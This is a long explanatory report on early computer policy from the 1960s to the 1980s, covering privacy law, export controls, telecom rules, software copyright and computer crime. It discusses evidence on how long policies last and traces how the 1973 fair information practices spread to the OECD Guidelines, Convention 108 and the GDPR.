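# Early Computer Policy and Its Lasting Effects: What Survived from the 1960s to the 1980s, and What It Suggests for AI Governance

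## What did early computer policy cover, and what counts as a lasting effect?

Early computer policy consists of the laws, regulations, treaties, technical standards and official reports through which governments first tried to influence how people built, sold and used computers. Most of it dates from 1965 to 1988 and comes from the United States and Western Europe. It dealt with the records that organisations keep about people, exports of powerful machines, encryption, the telephone lines that connected computers, the ownership of software and chip designs, and computer break-ins. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence today want some of them to last for decades, and the early measures are old enough to show how rules about computers hold up over time.

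### Mainframes, shared lines and the personal computer

In the mid-1960s a computer was usually a mainframe, a big machine that needed trained operators and belonged to a government body or a large company. When IBM, the dominant manufacturer, announced its System/360 line in April 1964, the monthly rent was $2,700 for a basic configuration and $115,000 for a typical large one. Purchase prices ran from $133,000 to $5.5 million, according to the announcement reprinted in Watt's *IBM System 360 Announcement*.

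Before 1960 the US government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in the computer field, by the estimate in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and machines were so few that an army laboratory could list every electronic stored-program computer in use in the country. Federal spending kept growing. A CIA memorandum on a talk by a federal procurement official in December 1965 put data processing at 3% of the federal budget. But private buying grew faster. The National Bureau of Standards, in *Computers in the Federal Government* (1977), counted more than 8,000 federal computers in fiscal year 1975 and more than 190,000 nationwide. The federal share of computers had fallen from 10% in 1967 to under 5%, although it was still about 11% by value. As that share fell, the government became less able to steer the industry through its own purchases.

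Because mainframes cost so much, engineers looked for ways to let many people use one at once. In time-sharing, a computer switches between users at separate terminals so quickly that each seems to have the machine alone. Under a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, a mainframe's power rose with the square of its price, so a machine at twice the price did four times the work. Four customers who would each have bought a small machine could therefore share a large one for half the total cost. By 1967, according to the National Research Council, twenty firms were competing for a $20 million market in time-shared services. Martin Greenberger of MIT had predicted in 1964 that an "information utility" might be as commonplace by 2000 as the telephone. Many people in business also came to expect computing to be concentrated in a few large centres, much as electricity generation was.

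The microprocessor, a computer's central circuitry on a single chip, shifted computing from a few large machines to many small ones. Intel delivered the first in 1971, hobbyists were building small machines around such chips by the mid-1970s, and IBM brought out its personal computer in 1981. American sales of computing equipment rose from $1.5 billion in 1960, or 0.3% of national output, to $154.8 billion in 1990, or 2.8%. Some of the rules below date from before this shift, some from after it, and several had to work in both periods.

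### Why governments stepped in

The public's first concern about computers was privacy. In the mid-1960s officials in Washington considered a national data center that would pool federal records for research, and a House subcommittee held hearings on it in July 1966. Its chairman, Cornelius Gallagher, warned that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets" (quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*). Television coverage followed, with a CBS investigation of surveillance just before Christmas 1971 and an ABC special two weeks later, according to History News Network.

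People feared a computerised dossier on every citizen before computers could compile one. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), an advisory committee called the possibility of one master file "currently remote", because separate computer systems had too little technical structure in common. The committee was more troubled by ordinary systems such as the National Driver Register, which let each US state check licence applicants against other states' lists of withdrawn licences. Its automatic matching produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Clerks cut these by hand to about 500 probable ones, and the operators estimated that a quarter of those were wrong. About 125 people a day might therefore have to prove that their licence had not been withdrawn. Every application was searched because that cost less than picking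 out the suspicious ones, not because anyone had designed the register to harm applicants.

Exports raised a separate question because fast computers had both military and civilian uses. Nuclear weapons laboratories were among the keenest buyers, and half of the Stretch supercomputers that IBM sold in the early 1960s were used for weapons research and design. But fast computers were also useful for banking and weather forecasting, and a buyer could change a machine's use after delivery. The United States and its allies therefore used CoCom, a committee that had coordinated their restrictions on strategic goods since 1949, to decide which models to sell to communist countries. Encryption posed a similar problem. Governments had long treated codes as a military matter, but banks and other firms that sent data over telephone lines needed them too.

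Most of those lines belonged to AT&T, a regulated monopoly. Its tariff, the price list and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device that AT&T had not supplied. Its prices also suited conversation better than data. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) describes how a customer whose terminal sent data for only seconds might still pay for three minutes, until AT&T cut the minimum to one minute in 1970. *History of Computer Communications* lists three open problems that the FCC official Bernard Strassburg named in a speech in October 1966: entry to the market, the cost of lines, and the privacy of information. The FCC opened a formal inquiry the next month and received over 3,000 pages of responses from more than sixty organisations, according to *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer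 and Communications Services* (Dunn). The FCC had to decide where communication, which it regulated, ended and computing began. This was hard because telephone companies had begun to run their own networks with computers.

People rarely asked who owned a program while programmers wrote each one for a particular machine. Before the System/360 there were no commercial software companies, according to IBM's own history, and a customer who changed computers had to start from scratch. Once a program could run on a whole family of machines, it was worth selling and copying. Lawyers then had to ask whether copyright, which protected books, also protected instructions to a machine. In the 1980s, Japanese manufacturers came to dominate the memory chip market, and American firms wanted their chip designs protected against copying too.

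Time-sharing also put strangers' files on one machine, and MIT's first such system lacked the security its users needed. Laws against theft and trespass were a poor fit for misuse of these systems, since someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. The 1973 committee at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare thought that most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favours, so a law against breaking in would miss much of the problem.

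### The main measures, 1965 to 1988

- 1965: Brooks Act (US), formally U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-306* (1965). Central coordination of federal agencies' purchase and use of computers.
- 1968: Carterfone decision (US). Customers may attach other firms' devices to the telephone network if the devices do no harm to it.
- 1970: Fair Credit Reporting Act (US). Duties for credit bureaus and rights for the people they report on.
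- 1970: Data Protection Act (the West German state of Hesse). The first data protection statute.
- 1971: First Computer Inquiry, final decision (US). No telephone-style regulation of data processing.
- 1973: Data Act (Sweden). The first national data protection statute, with permits for computerised personal files.
- 1973: *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (US). A proposed code of fair information practices.
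- 1974: Privacy Act (US). Rules for federal agencies' records about individuals.
- 1975: Part 68 of the FCC's rules (US). Technical conditions for connecting equipment to the telephone network.
- 1977: Data Encryption Standard (US). A government-approved cipher for unclassified federal data.
- 1977: Federal Data Protection Act (West Germany). National rules for public bodies and private firms.
- 1978: Law on computing, files and liberties (France). Rules on personal data and a national commission to supervise them.
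- 1978: Computer Crimes Act (Florida). The first US state statute on computer crime.
- 1979: Export Administration Act (US). Licences for exports of civilian goods with military uses.
- 1980: Second Computer Inquiry (US). The distinction between basic and enhanced services.
- 1980: Privacy Guidelines of the OECD, the club of industrial democracies. Non-binding principles on personal data and its movement across borders.
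- 1980: Computer Software Copyright Act (US). Express copyright rules for programs.
- 1981: Convention 108 (Council of Europe). The first binding treaty on data protection.
- 1984: Data Protection Act (UK). A public register of computer users who hold personal data.
- 1984: Semiconductor Chip Protection Act (US). A special right in the layout of chips.
- 1984: Revised CoCom computer controls (Western allies). New performance limits on sales to communist countries.
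- 1986: Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US). Federal crimes of unauthorised access, expanding a narrower law of 1984.
- 1986: Electronic Communications Privacy Act (US). Wiretap protections for electronic messages.
- 1987: Computer Security Act (US). Security standards and training for unclassified federal systems.
- 1988: Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act (US). Procedures for agencies that compare their files on individuals.

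### Four tests of a lasting effect

People who say that a law "lasted" may mean any of four things, and the answers can differ for the same law.

- *Legal survival*: the measure, or an amended version of it, is still in force.
- *Working effect*: the measure still changes what governments, firms or individuals do.
- *Descent*: later laws copied its wording, structure or categories, whether or not the original is still in force.
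- *Counterfactual effect*: what happened differs from what would have happened had nobody adopted the measure.

Suppose an imaginary country passes a Tape Register Act in 1975. The Act requires every firm that keeps personal records on magnetic tape to register each reel with a ministry and name an officer responsible for it. Firms comply for fifteen years. Then they move their records to disks, which the Act does not cover, and registrations fall to zero. The Act still meets the test of legal survival because parliament never repeals it, but it fails the test of working effect because it no longer changes what anyone does.

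If a neighbouring country copied the clause on responsible officers into a 1982 law covering records in any medium, the Tape Register Act would also pass the test of descent, even if parliament had repealed it. Its counterfactual effect depends on what the large banks and insurers would have done without it. The Act may have changed little, even in its busy years, if they had already agreed in 1974 to appoint such officers, but it may have changed a good deal if they had fought the idea.

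Computing research has an example of the opposite pattern, in which a law's effect outlasts the law. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. The restriction, known as the Mansfield Amendment, was short-lived, but the National Research Council holds that the amendment and the mood behind it shortened the time horizons of government research support over the longer term. A sceptic can say that the mood would have had the same result without the amendment.

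The tests also require different evidence. Legal survival can be checked in the statute book. If a legislature repeals a statute and passes a new one on the same subject, this report treats the old one as ended and counts whatever the new one took from it as descent. Working effect requires evidence of conduct, such as enforcement cases, staff, or the design of products. Drafting records are better evidence of descent than similar wording, because two legislatures with the same problem can arrive at similar words independently.

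Counterfactual effect is the hardest to establish because no one can observe what would have happened without the policy. Eleven years after the Brooks Act, GAO, Congress's audit office, reported the General Services Administration's estimate that the scheme, which that agency ran, had saved over $2 billion. Savings are the difference between what agencies spent and what they would have spent otherwise, and only the first was recorded. The General Services Administration also had the most reason to make the estimate large. Better evidence comes from a similar country that did not adopt the measure, or from behavior that changed when the measure took effect and had no other obvious cause.

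### Two cautions

Policies that survive are easier to notice than those that fail. Lawyers cite statutes that are still in force, officials apply them, and influential texts may have their anniversaries marked. Zweifel-Keegan (2023), in *A view from DC*, celebrated fifty years of the 1973 American principles on personal records. The committee that wrote those principles had also asked Congress for a legal right to withhold one's Social Security number from anyone without specific federal authority to request it, but the anniversary column leaves that proposal out. Anyone who chooses cases from the old computer rules that people still discuss will conclude that computer rules last. The list above includes measures regardless of what became of them, but it has a similar bias because it omits bills that never passed. It therefore cannot provide a survival rate, which requires studies that follow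 whole sets of policies from their beginning.

A rule can also last without being good. AT&T's long-lived ban on other firms' equipment kept useful devices off the network. In 1959 Thomas Carter invented the Carterfone, which connected mobile radios to ordinary telephones. AT&T warned its customers of penalties if they used it, and the FCC did not strike down the ban until 1968. A rule can stay in place because the firms that profit from it defend it, or because repeal is nobody's priority. A duty to register reels of tape is no better because it has lasted fifty years. Some good measures should end. An export control aimed at one adversary, for example, has no purpose once that adversary is gone.

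## How long do policies usually last?

Referendums are useful for estimating how often policies survive, because states record the measures voters reject as well as those they approve. In November 1930 Oregon's voters approved a state income tax by 105,189 votes to 95,207, or 52.49%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 316-317, Progressive Income Tax Referendum (1930)*. Voters in neighbouring Washington overwhelmingly approved one in 1932, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, and the legislature adopted a sales tax the next year. Goodman (2012), in *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven't) Shaped Metro Portland*, attributes the difference largely to historical accident. Eighty years later, hardly any politician dared to propose a sales tax in Oregon or an income tax in Washington.

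The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used the two states as his example in November 2023, when he announced a study of whether old choices usually last like this. He described the method and results in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023).

### Close votes as an experiment

Popular measures are more likely both to pass and to be law decades later, so comparing all policies that passed with all those that failed would partly measure the effect of popularity. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, a statistical method that compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it.

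He first collected more than 800 policies from referendums held since 1900 in a subset of US states. Each result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. Oregon's income tax vote barely qualified. Bad weather on election day may decide a vote this close, so the policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should be alike on average in everything but the result. *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, a study of the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1994, relies on the same reasoning, since which party wins a nearly tied district is close to random.

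Next he traced each policy through the later statutes and recorded whether it, or some version of it, was in force after a given number of years. The last step was to compare the two sides at the threshold:

effect after *t* years = share of narrowly passed policies in force at *t* − share of narrowly failed policies in force at *t*

Just after the vote, this effect is close to 100 percentage points, since only the winners become law. It shrinks whenever someone repeals a winner or enacts a loser. Freitas-Groff found that it was still more than 40 points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. Most of the shrinkage came from measures that narrowly failed. Many of them passed within the next few years or decades, and then the number of late adoptions levelled off.

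### What the numbers imply

Of every 100 policies that narrowly passed, just under 80 are in force a century later, compared with just under 40 of every 100 that narrowly failed. The second group shows what would have happened to the first if the vote had gone the other way. So about half of the surviving policies in the first group would be law anyway, and the rest are law because of the vote.

Strictly, the figures show that at most half of the first group's survivors would have existed anyway. The share could be lower because some policies may be law today only because they failed at first, for instance if an early victory would have provoked a backlash and a permanent repeal. At the extreme the figures allow, this would be true of 20 of the second group's 40, and only a quarter of the first group's survivors would have existed anyway. But Freitas-Groff looked for backlash and found only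 slight signs of it, so "about half" is a reasonable estimate.

If computer laws follow the same pattern as these referendum measures, it is not surprising that a statute from the 1970s is still in force. We also can't infer much from its survival about how much difference it made, because the chance that a similar law would exist today without it would be close to even.

Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect has a half-life of about 50 years and that a victory adds an average of 100 years or more to a policy's time in force. The average is so high because the decay slows down. At a constant rate of decay, a 50-year half-life would give an average of only 72 years, and an effect of 40 points after one century would fall to 16 points (40% of 40%) after two. He expects the effect after two centuries to be well above 16 points. These long-run estimates rely on extrapolation, because his data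 begin in 1900 and only votes from 1923 or earlier were a century old when he wrote.

Even the shorter figure is far above the five or so extra years of a policy that charities comparing causes by cost-effectiveness typically credited to a policy victory. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the summary, objected that the number of years and the benefit per year are not independent. An analyst might choose a short period because the benefits of a law fade while it remains in force. Freitas-Groff accepted the point and said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of 150, but he still thought five to ten years was too low by a factor of ten.

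The 40-point figure also applies only to measures already on the ballot. Backers of a defeated measure often try again, which reduces the importance of any single vote. If nobody else would have taken up the idea, getting it proposed and passed has a larger effect, which he estimates at about 60 points. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that winning on a later attempt has the same effect as winning on the first.

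### Repeals in Congress

The early computer measures came from legislatures and government agencies, not from referendums. Freitas-Groff also examined state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums outside the United States, and saw a similar pattern, though in smaller samples that cover less time. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied Congress over a longer period. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched newspapers, reference works and books from each period for major repeals between 1877 and 2012, as Ragusa explains in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live with an illness, to estimate how long laws last before repeal and what makes repeal come sooner.

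Laws are hard to repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over a 60-year period into reauthorisations, amendments, appropriations, repeals and new laws, and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law is most likely to be repealed within ten years of passage, and that the probability then drops steeply.

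Party politics had the largest effect on when laws were repealed. Repeals cluster when a majority party is united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority, with a backlog of laws it wants to undo. The Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 fit this description, and the Republican majorities of the late 1990s repealed the Glass-Steagall banking law and the national speed limit. For a majority returning from a long spell in the minority, according to LegBranch, a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal (a 208% increase). More unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were also unusually likely to be repealed.

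Whether a law worked badly seems to have mattered much less. Ragusa finds little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems, and he regards politicians' talk of removing defective laws as cover for partisan aims. If he is right, a law's survival is weak evidence that it works.

The drop in repeals after ten years could occur even if laws don't get harder to repeal as they age. Suppose Congress passes 100 contentious laws, each with a 10% chance of repeal every year, and 100 uncontroversial ones that it will never repeal. In the first year, it repeals 5% of the 200. After ten years, only about 35 of the contentious laws remain, and the annual rate has fallen to 2.6%, although no law has become harder to repeal. The count also leaves out bills that failed, so it cannot show which laws Congress would have enacted later anyway.

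### Why policies stay in place

Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is salience, the amount of attention that the public and politicians give to an issue. A policy's backers tend to force a vote when interest is unusually high, so interest tends to fall back to its ordinary level afterwards. The result then lasts, whether the policy passed or failed, because changing it would take another campaign and few people still care enough to run one.

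In an older theory, Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* (1995) argues that policies last because people who gain from a policy act in ways that make it worth more to them later. A farmer who receives a subsidy for growing sugar beet, for example, may buy machinery that is useless for other crops, and will then fight harder to keep the subsidy. In their model, this can leave everyone in a country worse off than under some other sequence of policies. Ragusa also attributes the difficulty of repeal partly to beneficiaries, and partly to two features of Congress. Parties defend their past laws because those laws are part of their reputation. Repeal also leaves little to bargain over, because the only alternative to the current law is whatever came before it, whereas the sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms to win votes.

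The referendum data favour salience, though not decisively. If policies built their own support, opinion should move towards them after they pass, but Freitas-Groff finds no evidence that it does. He also finds that a policy's importance did not predict persistence, whether measured by his own five-point score or by official forecasts of its budgetary cost. Policies that received more news coverage before the election season, or that directly affected more people, persisted less, as the salience theory predicts, because people keep thinking about such policies. However, the differences were modest, and the number of people affected could be a measure of importance as much as of attention. Much of the case for salience is that the rival explanations fit the data less well.

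The failed measures are another reason to doubt that policies last only because their beneficiaries defend them. More than 60% of the policies that narrowly lost were still not law a century later, and a policy that never took effect has no recipients to defend it. A defender of the older theory can reply that the status quo has beneficiaries too. If voters reject a ban on cages for hens, for example, egg producers keep buying cages and so have a reason to oppose a later ban.

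Constant attention does not guarantee repeal either. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies the three major campaigns since 1900 to repeal a domestic policy, using Ragusa and Birkhead's count of *New York Times* articles that contained both "Congress" and "repeal".

- Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, won ratification in 1919 and fell in 1933.
- The Taft–Hartley Act, a labour law of 1947, survived even though Democratic platforms called for its full or partial repeal nine times between 1948 and 1980.
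- The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, survived a Republican campaign that peaked and failed in 2017.

Prohibition was formally the hardest of the three to undo, because repeal required another constitutional amendment, yet it was the only one overturned. Attention keeps a policy open to challenge, but its opponents still need enough votes to overturn it.

### Where the base rate may mislead

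The referendum estimate may be too high for popular policies, which are likely to pass sooner or later even if they lose a particular vote. Later in November 2023, Freitas-Groff described a revised version of the paper that simulated this. For measures with more than 55% support, the simulated effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, which would reduce 40 points to roughly 30. States that require more than a simple majority provide a partial check. Results there looked similar, but the data are noisy and the supermajority requirement also makes repeal harder.

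Negotiable policies may be a bigger exception. Voters accept or reject a referendum measure as it stands, whereas legislators can soften a defeated bill and try again. In his case studies of Congress, Freitas-Groff found that failed policies often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw a similar tendency with taxes. He says the first vote on such policies might have no effect in the long run on whether some version passes. This matters for computer policy because legislators can bargain over penalties, exemptions and thresholds. His data did not cover federal regulations, another common form of computer policy, but he guessed that they persist in much the same way, with a somewhat better chance that the losing side later gets a weaker version.

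Loose substitutes are harder to detect. He counted a policy as present if a recognisable version of it was in force, but a legislature can reach the same end by a different route. For example, a state that rejects an animal welfare rule might later adopt a policy that shrinks its farming sector. He suspects this is rare, because substitutes should be easier to find in some fields than in others, yet persistence hardly varied by topic. He also had too few cases of any one kind of policy to say whether specialised fields, which may include computing, follow their own patterns.

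Technology can make a law irrelevant while it remains in force, as disks did to the imaginary register of magnetic tapes. Freitas-Groff checked whether obsolete laws had inflated his results, but the effect grew when he left them out, because legislatures often repeal such laws. His data record whether a policy is in force, not how much effect it has. Grilo asked whether researchers could track outcomes instead, such as the number of hens in cages. Freitas-Groff suggests that because policies are so rarely repealed for political reasons, a policy's influence may depend more on whether technology makes it obsolete.

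Politicians can also weaken a law without repealing it. Ragusa points out that Congress can amend it, withhold its funding or fail to renew it. When Republicans could not repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, they cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero and left the rest of the law largely in place.

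## How did a 1973 list of privacy principles spread around the world?

In July 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed a code of fair information practices, a short list of duties for anyone who keeps records about people. Congress never enacted the code in the form the committee wanted, but most countries now have data privacy laws that rest on similar principles. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, dates the international consensus on them to the late 1970s. British and Swedish committees had already published much of the same list in 1972, although Americans often credit the US committee with originating the principles.

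### How the committee chose its five practices

Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up the committee because of public worry about automated files. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired it from May 1972 until she had to leave in January 1973. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, then took over. Most members felt no urgency at first. Some expected better access controls to prevent any trouble, and others mainly saw the benefits of large data networks. By their own account in the department's report, they came to share the public's concern as they heard over 100 witnesses and read studies by similar bodies in Britain, Canada and Sweden.

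The committee thought that a general right to privacy, enforced by courts, would fail as a remedy. Someone who loses a job because of a false record may never learn that the record exists, and people who do find out can rarely prove enough financial loss to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Judges also decide one dispute at a time, so they would be slow to build general rules. Another proposal was a federal agency that would license every automated system of personal records, but the committee doubted that the public would support a large enough agency and feared that licensing would delay useful systems.

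They also disagreed with the usual definition of privacy. In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin had called it the claim of people to determine for themselves what others learn about them. The committee objected that this gives one side the whole decision. A bank and its customer both need the customer's record, so both should have a say in what the record contains and what happens to it. The committee called this idea mutuality and derived five principles from it:

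- Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how its keeper uses it.
- People must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Organisations that create, keep, use or pass on personal records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

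The committee wanted a federal statute that would apply these principles to automated systems in both government and business. Violators would face criminal penalties and lawsuits, including class actions for punitive damages. Each organisation would have to publish a yearly notice of its systems, name one person responsible for each, and log every use of the data. To show that such rules were practical, the committee cited the Social Security Administration, which already let people check and correct their earnings records. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which applied a version of the principles only to federal agencies.

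### The OECD Guidelines and Convention 108

By 1980 more than a third of OECD members had passed laws on personal data, and the laws differed. A firm that sent payroll or insurance files abroad might have to satisfy several of them. Some countries required a licence to export personal data, because they feared that firms would move their files to "data havens" with weak rules or none. According to OECD (1980), such restrictions could seriously disrupt banking and insurance. A group of experts under Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, therefore wrote common guidelines, which the OECD adopted on 23 September 1980. They contain eight principles:

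- *Collection limitation*: organisations should collect data within limits, by lawful and fair means, and where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent.
- *Data quality*: data should be relevant to their purpose, accurate, complete and up to date.
- *Purpose specification*: organisations should state their purposes no later than the time of collection.
- *Use limitation*: any use outside those purposes needs consent or legal authority.
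- *Security safeguards*: organisations should protect data against risks such as loss and unauthorised access.
- *Openness*: people should have a ready way to learn what kinds of data exist, why, and who controls them.
- *Individual participation*: people should be able to see and challenge data about themselves.
- *Accountability*: the data controller, the party that decides on the contents and use of the data, should answer for compliance.

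The eight principles cover everything in the American five and add limits on collecting data. They also include two requirements, stating purposes and naming a responsible party, that the American committee had put in its detailed rules, in some version, rather than in its principles.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was working on a treaty at the same time. Its governments adopted the text six days before the OECD adopted the Guidelines, and opened it for signature in January 1981. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981) is usually called Convention 108. The two drafting groups kept in close contact and tried to avoid needless differences, but some remained. Only the Convention is binding. It applies to automatic processing, though states may extend it to paper files. The OECD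 experts chose to cover both automatic processing and paper files, partly because a record-keeper could otherwise escape the rules by going back to paper.

Both texts gave governments a practical reason to adopt the principles. Under the Guidelines, a member country should generally not restrict data flows to another member that substantially observes the Guidelines. Under the Convention, a state may not block flows to another party solely to protect privacy, with a few exceptions. A country without a privacy law therefore risked losing access to foreign data and could reduce that risk by passing one.

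The OECD Guidelines and the Council of Europe's treaty are both still in use. OECD (2013) revised the Guidelines but left the eight principles unchanged, and the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) is a modernised version of the treaty.

### Two principles from 1973 to the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out its basic principles in Article 5: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation; accuracy; storage limitation; security; and accountability. All five American practices have some counterpart in the GDPR, but two changed a good deal.

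Limits on secondary use became more flexible. Suppose a hospital collects patients' addresses to send appointment letters, and later wants to use them to invite patients to a new screening programme. An insurer also offers to buy the list. Under the American committee's rules, the hospital would need consent for any use that patients would not reasonably understand to be part of its stated purposes. Selling the list would clearly require consent, and sending the screening invitations might too.

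Under the OECD Guidelines, the hospital must state its purposes when it collects the addresses, but it may add new ones later if it specifies them and they are "not incompatible" with the old ones. It could probably send the screening invitations without asking anyone, but it would still need consent or legal authority to sell the list. Convention 108 has the same compatibility test and also requires purposes to be legitimate, but its rule on purposes does not mention consent. The convention lets states make exceptions for interests such as state security, tax collection and the suppression of crime, if the exceptions are necessary in a democratic society.

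Article 5 of the GDPR is close to the Convention here. Purposes must now be explicit as well as legitimate, and archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. Article 6 brings back consent as one way to justify an incompatible use. Organisations therefore have to state their purposes in advance, but individuals can no longer veto new uses that are close to the old ones.

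The right of correction mostly grew stronger. The American committee would have let people dispute whether a record was accurate, complete, relevant or worth keeping. An organisation that disagreed would have had to note the person's claim and include it whenever it passed on the disputed data. The OECD Guidelines added erasure as a possible result of a successful challenge and a right to reasons when an organisation refuses access, but they dropped the requirement to note disputes. Convention 108 added a right to a remedy when an organisation ignores a request, but it limited correction and erasure to data processed in breach of national rules.

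Under the GDPR, organisations' duty of accuracy in Article 5 includes taking every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have their data corrected and to complete a record with a statement of their own, which restores part of the purpose of the note of dispute.

### Who had the ideas first?

DON CIO's *Fair Information Practices* (2010), a page by the US Navy's information office, gives the usual American account, in which the committee proposed the practices in 1973, the OECD revised them in 1980, and that version became the basis of privacy law in many places, including the EU.

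The dates do not fit this account well. In 1972 a British government committee under Kenneth Younger had already proposed ten safeguards for computerised personal data. The committee's remit covered only private organisations. It asked the industry to adopt the safeguards voluntarily, and the British Computer Society did so through a professional code. The American committee summarised all ten in an appendix to its own report. The table shows which elements appear in each list.

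| Element | Younger, 1972 | US five practices, 1973 | OECD, 1980 | Convention 108, 1981 | GDPR Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secret files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as transparency |
| Limits on new uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as accuracy |
| No more data than needed | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit on storage | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
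| Extra protection for sensitive data | No | No | No | Yes | No, but in Article 9 |

Two elements of Article 5, data minimisation and storage limitation, are on Younger's list but not among the five American principles. The American committee required organisations to remove outdated data from computer files only in its detailed rules. The committee went further than Younger by forbidding secret systems and by requiring the individual's consent for new uses, where Younger had asked only for "appropriate authorization".

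Sweden had also passed a privacy statute by the time the American report came out, based on a draft that a Swedish commission published in 1972. The statute gave people free access to their data, a right to have errors corrected or a rebuttal added to the file, and a veto over new uses. The American committee had read the Swedish draft, so some of the influence may have run from Europe to America.

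The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) says that the treaty's drafters started from two resolutions that the Council's governments had adopted in 1973 and 1974, and added to them in light of later national laws. The work on those resolutions went back to a 1968 request from the Council's parliamentary assembly, and a committee of experts was already preparing them in 1972. The OECD now describes its Guidelines as the first internationally agreed privacy principles, which overlooks these resolutions.

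These groups read one another's reports, and the United States later sent observers to the meetings on Convention 108. World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Resource* announced the publication of transcripts from six of the American committee's meetings, but these can only show what the Americans were thinking. Files from the European drafters would be better evidence of what they borrowed.

Even so, Europe would very probably have adopted much the same principles if the American committee had never met. Officials in several countries were dealing with the same kinds of computers and complaints, and the remedies are fairly obvious once someone asks how a file kept by strangers could hurt the person it describes. There is a stronger case that the report made a difference in the United States, where it shaped the Privacy Act and supplied the phrase "fair information practices". It may also have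 made the OECD's principles easier for the US government to accept, since federal agencies already followed something similar.

### Why one count has 172 countries and another 144

*172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts every country that has enacted such a law since Sweden did in 1973. The total had reached 172 by March 2025, an average of 3.3 new countries a year. Since 2020, the average has risen to 5.4 a year.

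In January 2025 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted 144 countries, fewer than Greenleaf, as Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey report in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. The two months between the counts explain almost none of the gap, because Greenleaf's count has recently grown by only about one country every two months. Most of the gap must come from what each count includes. The IAPP's directory lists only comprehensive laws, so it leaves out the United States, where separate statutes cover federal agencies, credit reports, health records and so on. The title of the IAPP article also refers to laws in effect, whereas Greenleaf dates laws by enactment, which often comes a year or more before they apply. A count that included laws covering only the public sector, or treated territories such as Hong Kong as countries, would be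 higher still.

Neither number measures the influence of the 1973 report. According to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, many of the laws passed or amended in late 2024 brought those countries closer to international standards such as the GDPR. Malaysia, for example, adopted a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches and a requirement to appoint data protection officers. The American committee had not proposed a breach deadline, and legislators today can copy the GDPR without having heard of the committee.

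### Did the list displace something stronger?

*Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) argues that the committee's success did harm. Ozer, who founded the technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, points out that people had proposed tougher rules before 1973. At a symposium in 1968, the law professor Arthur Miller called for "controls on input" and said of some sensitive data, "we just shouldn't collect it—period!" Computer People for Peace, a group of computer industry workers, asked Congress for strict limits on collection and a right to have data deleted.

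California's voters went furthest by adding a right to privacy to the state constitution in November 1972, with 62.9% in favour. The right applied to businesses as well as government and was meant to stop both from stockpiling unnecessary information. Anyone who intruded on privacy would have to show a compelling public need.

In Ozer's account, the national debate then turned from whether organisations should collect data to how they should handle it. Westin, who had warned about surveillance in 1967, argued in 1972 for balancing privacy against society's need for data. Ware wanted proposals that the "real world" could accept. Miller and other committee members argued for limits on collection, but the group settled for procedures. Miller conceded that these would not make individuals as powerful as institutions, but hoped they would at least keep the imbalance from growing. Ozer argues that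 this led to decades of American law based on notice and choice, in which companies publish a policy and people click to agree.

A defender of the committee can reply that Congress did most of the weakening, since the committee had asked for a binding code that covered private firms and provided damages for victims. Ozer agrees that nobody implemented the practices as intended, and describes how Congress and the Ford White House struck a deal that left business out of the Privacy Act. A federal commission with Ware as vice-chair then studied the private sector until 1977 and, in her view, recommended no meaningful rules for it. The committee also did not offer its code as a substitute for a right to privacy. It said it would support such a right, but not as the only or best protection against computerised records.

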